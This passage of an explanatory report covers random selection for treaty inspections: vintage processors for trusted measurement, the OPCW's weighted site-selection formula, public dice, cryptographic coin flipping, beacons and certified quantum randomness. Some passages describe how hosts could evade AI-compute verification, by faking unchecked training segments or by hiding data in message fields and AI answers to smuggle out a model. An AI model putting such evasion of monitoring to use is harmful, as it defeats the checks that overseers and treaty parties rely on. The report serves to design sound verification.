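They also warn that random selection doesn't solve every problem. The copies must stay identical after the monitor chooses, so the monitor must keep track of both the copies it takes home and the one it leaves behind, which may stand in a host building far from any border. A host that can secretly open the chosen copy overnight doesn't need to guess which one the monitor will pick. Dismantling also reveals only departures from the agreed design, so it would miss a secret key in the design itself.

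The choice of copies must be unpredictable, because a host that knew it in advance would tamper with one copy and always succeed. But this draw is easier to arrange than an inspection draw. The host has certified every copy and has no reason to care which one the monitor uses, so the monitor can roll its own dice in private.

### Processors from the 1970s

A monitor that takes a copy home also has to understand what is inside, and imaging a large modern chip can take months. Kütt and Glaser avoided modern processors in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). They built a prototype warhead-measurement system around an Apple IIe home computer and its MOS 6502 processor. Both were made in the early 1980s, to designs that predate any plan to use them for this purpose. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system*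 (2019), Glaser says they wanted to avoid a host building "a machine that always gives you a green light when you want it to".

The 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while current processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. In the prototype, the 6502 records the energies of 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 groups, and compares the totals with those from a warhead that both parties accept as genuine. This takes two to three minutes.

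Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a chip. It has so little computing power that a hidden program would be hard to fit in, and nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for a system that did not yet exist. The second reason applies only to chips whose age the parties can establish, since a manufacturer still makes the 6502. It also doesn't cover the newer parts on the two expansion cards that Kütt and Glaser designed for the detector.

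An inspection draw needs less computing than this measurement. If the parties publish the seed immediately, they don't need a trusted processor, because each can recalculate the list on its own computer. An old processor would be more useful for handling a seed that must stay secret until the inspections are over.

### How the OPCW selects chemical plants

Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention leave the draw to an international body, the OPCW. It selects at random from thousands of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals but could be misused to make ingredients for weapons. In 2015, 4,278 sites were open to inspection and the budget covered 169 visits, 34 of them to sites inspectors had seen before (Gulay and Forman, *Data Analytics and the CWC*, 2015).

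The sites do not all have the same chance. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the formula, which has been in use since 2008. The secretariat first gives each state two kinds of points:

- geographical points = 1 + ½√n, where n is the number of its sites
- technical points = 1 + ½√S, where S is the sum of its sites' relevance scores

A site's relevance score depends on the number of plants there, how much they produce, what they make and how recently inspectors visited. Making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine multiplies it by seven. If G and T are the state's shares of all geographical and technical points, a site with score a has this chance in each draw:

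½ × (G/n + T × a/S)

The square roots give states with few sites a larger share of the points than strict proportion would. A state with 100 sites gets six geographical points and a state with four gets two, so the first state has three times the points for 25 times the sites. Based on this part of the formula alone, each site in the second state is about eight times as likely to be chosen.

Since 2012 the secretariat has also divided each state's uninspected sites into three pools by relevance. It takes 85% of first visits from the top pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. In 2015 this left about seven visits for all the bottom pools in the world. A host could make inspection of a forbidden activity less likely by putting it at a site with a low score. It could identify such a site from the published formula, without predicting any random numbers.

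The states argued mostly about these weights, as Sengupta and Hassan describe in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. From 2002 to 2007 the secretariat first picked a state, with equal chances for all, and then a site within it. The treaty also says that states' proposals should influence the selection, but the states could not agree on how. Several plans between 2004 and 2007 would have let them nominate sites for extra weight. In May 2007 the Director-General announced a formula without nominations as an interim measure. This interim method was revised in 2011, and the secretariat was still reporting on its performance in the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023).

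Sengupta and Hassan also tested the geographical part of the formula by calculating the expected number of states where inspectors would find at least one violation. For 100 inspections, each with a 1% chance of finding a violation, that number was 0.949 when every state had equal odds, 0.978 under the 2008 formula and 0.982 with the best possible weights. The formula is therefore close to the best by this measure, though a state might prefer a different one.

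The draw itself is harder for states to check. According to Gulay and Forman, staff run several simulations before the Director-General makes the official draw. Neither their presentation nor the 2011 note explains where the program gets its random numbers or how a state could repeat the draw. States can use the annual reports to check whether the results fit the formula over time, and the OPCW's internal auditors examined the selection methods for another class of plants in 2017. But statistics could not reveal that somebody had known one year's list beforehand, or had run the program twice and kept the better result. There is no evidence that either has happened. States have to trust the secretariat's staff and computers, as they already do for the inspections.

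The treaty's limits also make some inspections predictable. Each year, a state can receive at most three of these visits plus a number equal to 5% of its sites, up to a total of 20. A state with 20 sites therefore knows after its fourth visit that no more will come that year. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found the same weakness in a method for checking the training of AI models, in which a verifier re-runs ten random segments of a training run. If the verifier reveals its choices gradually, a cheat who has seen all ten can fake the remaining segments. They suggest giving each segment an independent chance of being checked, so that nobody knows the total in advance.

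### Public dice

Election officials in the US state of Colorado have shown how to run a draw that outsiders can repeat. In the statewide audits, counties submit their records of the ballots before the draw, as Calandrino and colleagues advise. Members of the public then take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have a 20-digit seed. A published method turns the seed into a list of ballots to examine.

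Twenty digits contain about 66 bits of entropy. A slightly loaded die does little harm, because even if one face came up 20% of the time instead of 10%, the seed would still have at least 46 bits of min-entropy. Someone who can make a die land on chosen numbers is more dangerous. If they control the last two digits and have a hidden computer, they can pick from 100 possible lists, as many as the host in the earlier example could get by choosing among 100 phrases. Rival delegations can prevent this by bringing their own dice, rolling them under cups and lifting the cups together.

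The parties then need to trust only their own dice and what they saw in the room. An absent state has to rely on witnesses or video. A public seed also makes the list of selections public, which suits ballots that are locked away better than sites that a host can clear before inspectors arrive.

### Coin flipping between two devices

Parties that cannot meet can use commitments instead of cups. Cryptographers call this coin flipping, and it works as follows:

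1. Each party's own device picks a random 256-bit value.
2. Each party publishes a hash of that value together with its own name and the date.
3. Once both hashes are public, the parties reveal their values and check them against the hashes.
4. They XOR the two values to get the seed.

The values have to be long. If a party hashed only a site number from 0 to 99, its rival could hash all 100 possibilities and find the right one. The names are also needed, because without them a cheat could copy its rival's hash, wait for the rival to reveal its value, and reveal the same one, so that the XOR would always be zero.

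The seed is random as long as at least one party's value is random, so each party needs to trust only its own generator and the hash function. But the party that reveals its value second learns the result first and may refuse to continue if it dislikes the result, so the treaty needs a rule for that case.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies coin flipping to AI data centres. It proposes a device that hashes all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that a monitor can later ask to check samples of it. A host could hide data in the message fields that software fills with arbitrary numbers, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. Coin flipping prevents either party from choosing these numbers alone and using them to send secret messages.

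Each party installs its own random number generator. The two generators commit to long lists of values, then reveal and combine them ahead of time, and the device uses the results in a fixed order. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without electronics, give each party a copy of the traffic. Each party can then check that the device used the right numbers, so they don't both have to trust the same processor.

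Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published the design, but they expected that a small team could demonstrate it in a few months. The parties would still need physical monitoring to make sure that no other cable or transmitter carries data out of the building. Data could also leak through the AI's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large data centre could hide 40 megabits a second in those answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

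The monitor can choose samples with its own generator instead of a joint draw, because the hashes have fixed the data before it chooses and the checks take place in a facility that hides the contents from it. If 0.1% of the host's records are false, 3,200 random samples have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

### Public beacons

The parties can also agree in advance to use a public value that does not exist yet, such as the output of a randomness beacon at noon on a certain day. This is easy to organise, and anyone can look the value up afterwards. But the beacon's operator may see the value early or be able to choose it. NIST is a US government agency, so its beacon would be a poor sole source for an agreement between the United States and China.

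*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a public beacon that requires less trust. It measures entangled particles, and their results are linked more strongly than any answers arranged in advance could be, which shows that the raw results were new. The operator could still tamper with the results while processing them into a 512-bit value. The beacon therefore records the steps in several hash chains, in which each entry contains a hash of earlier ones. The chains refer to one another, so an altered entry would conflict with records elsewhere.

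Users must still trust that the measuring devices did not secretly communicate, which is hard to check from a distance, as Amer and colleagues note. They must also trust that the keepers of the chains are not all working together. Two rival states could each run a beacon and hash the outputs together, but both would have to commit to their values first so that neither could steer the result.

### Certified quantum randomness

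Users cannot verify that an ordinary generator's numbers are new. In an example from Amer and colleagues, an attacker replaces the generator with a memory stick of previously recorded random bits and keeps a copy. Certified randomness, the basis of their quantum immunizer, is meant to prevent this attack even when the user can access the machine only over the internet.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, demonstrated the method on a 56-qubit computer made by Quantinuum. The user sends the computer a series of randomly chosen quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on its qubits. For each circuit, the computer has to return one string of 56 bits. Some strings are more likely than others, and an honest quantum computer returns the likely ones more often. The user later calculates the true probabilities for a sample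 of the answers and computes a score:

score = 2^n × (average probability of the returned strings) − 1

Here n is the number of qubits. Suppose a two-qubit circuit produces its four possible strings with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Blind guesses have an average probability of 25% and score 0. Strings from a real quantum computer have an average probability of 36.5% and score 0.46. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1.

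A cheat could score well by simulating the circuits on an ordinary supercomputer and returning answers the cheat can predict. But each simulation would take about 100 seconds on all of Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and the answers had to arrive within 2.2 seconds on average. So the cheat could fake only some of the answers, and the rest had to come from quantum measurements that nobody could predict.

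The experiment collected 30,010 answers at 2.15 seconds each, and the tested sample scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3. Liu and colleagues calculated that at least 1,297 answers must have been genuinely quantum, which guarantees 71,313 bits of entropy. The guarantee holds against a cheat with four times Frontier's computing power, but against one with six times, at the same tolerance for error, the guaranteed rate rounds to zero. States that would join an AI treaty may have computing clusters larger than that.

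The user also has to trust several other things. The analysis covers only a cheat who mixes honest quantum answers with the best known simulations, and a better simulation method could weaken it. The circuits came from a secret 32-bit seed, and someone who learned the seed beforehand could have prepared the answers. Checking the 1,522 sampled answers took the equivalent of about 42 hours on the full Frontier supercomputer, so a small state would have to trust someone else's machine.

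A third party cannot tell from the records of such an experiment whether the user chose the circuits honestly or received the answers in time. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing this with a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The hash of the latest block determines the circuits, and the quantum computer's operator must post the computer's answers on the ledger before a deadline. Anyone can then repeat the checks. To stop people from running the process several times and keeping the best result, the rules accept only the first valid set of answers after a given time.

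Users then have to trust the ledger's timestamps and still need a supercomputer for the checks. Yeoh and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might be able to bias the block hash, which would weaken the guarantee that the circuits were unpredictable.

Amer and colleagues suggest that two rivals could instead choose the circuits by flipping coins, so that neither can arrange the answers with the operator. But parties that can flip coins fairly hardly need the quantum computer. Its advantage is that it produces more random bits than the parties put in, but choosing 50 of 1,000 sites takes only about 282 bits, which two ordinary devices can supply in a fraction of a second.

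### A fallback without cryptography

All these methods rely on cryptography at some step, except for dice that choose the sites directly. Cryptographic methods can fail long after people have come to depend on them. For example, MD5 and SHA-1 were once widely used hash functions, but researchers have found practical ways to make two different inputs with the same hash for each.

If a party could find two values with the same hash, it could commit to both and reveal whichever gave it the better inspection list. Nobody has publicly shown how to do this for SHA-256, but a treaty may have to last for decades. Blockchains and beacons also use digital signatures, which might have their own weaknesses.

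A treaty should therefore include a physical method that the parties have practised. They could put 1,000 numbered cards into identical opaque envelopes, let each side shuffle them, and lock the stack in a safe that carries both sides' seals. Before each visit they would open the top envelope together. Neither side would know the order in advance, and at the end they could open the remaining envelopes to check that every site appeared exactly once. Someone could still cheat by marking the envelopes or tampering with the seals, but diplomats can understand those risks more easily than they can understand elliptic curves.

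### A complete procedure

For routine inspections, the parties can combine private and public randomness so that nobody can rig the list of sites and it stays secret until the visits. The version below is for one host with 1,000 sites and a monitor that makes 50 visits a quarter.

1. **Fix the list.** The parties agree on a numbered register of sites, the program and the rule for turning random numbers into sites. Both keep a copy. The monitor may visit any site that the host declares late without a draw, so that the host cannot escape inspection by delaying a declaration.
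2. **Commit.** The monitor makes a secret seed with its own equipment, for example by rolling a ten-sided die 39 times in private, which gives more than 128 bits. It hashes the seed with each visit's number to get 50 secret values. It then publishes a hash of each value together with its own name, the quarter and the visit's number.
3. **Draw.** The host publicly rolls its own dice to get a 20-digit number. For each visit, the program hashes the secret value with the public number and divides the result by the number of sites not yet chosen. The remainder picks the site. The monitor can now calculate the whole list, but the host cannot.
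4. **Recompute.** When the inspectors arrive at a site, they reveal the secret value for that visit. The host checks it against the published hash and recalculates the site on its own computer. This tells the host nothing about later visits.
5. **Archive.** Both sides keep the register, the program, the hashes, the revealed values and a recording of the dice.

The host cannot predict the inspection list without the monitor's secret, and the monitor cannot steer the list because it commits to its values before the host rolls the dice. If several hosts take part, each can contribute a roll, provided they all reveal their rolls at the same time. The monitor must not generate its secret with equipment from a host, and it must prevent its own staff from selling the list. The monitor could also refuse to continue after seeing an unhelpful list, so the treaty has to deal with refusals here too.

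If the total were fixed at 50 visits, the host would know after the 50th that it was safe from inspection for the rest of the quarter. The parties can avoid this by making a secret value for each of the quarter's 90 days and using the hash to determine whether there is a visit that day, with a five-in-nine chance of one. The monitor would still make 50 visits on average, and usually between 41 and 59, but the host could never be sure that the last one was over.

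The archive should include any computer that either side used for the draw, kept under joint seal. In the American lottery fraud, investigators recovered the hidden code only because Wisconsin still had one of the machines.
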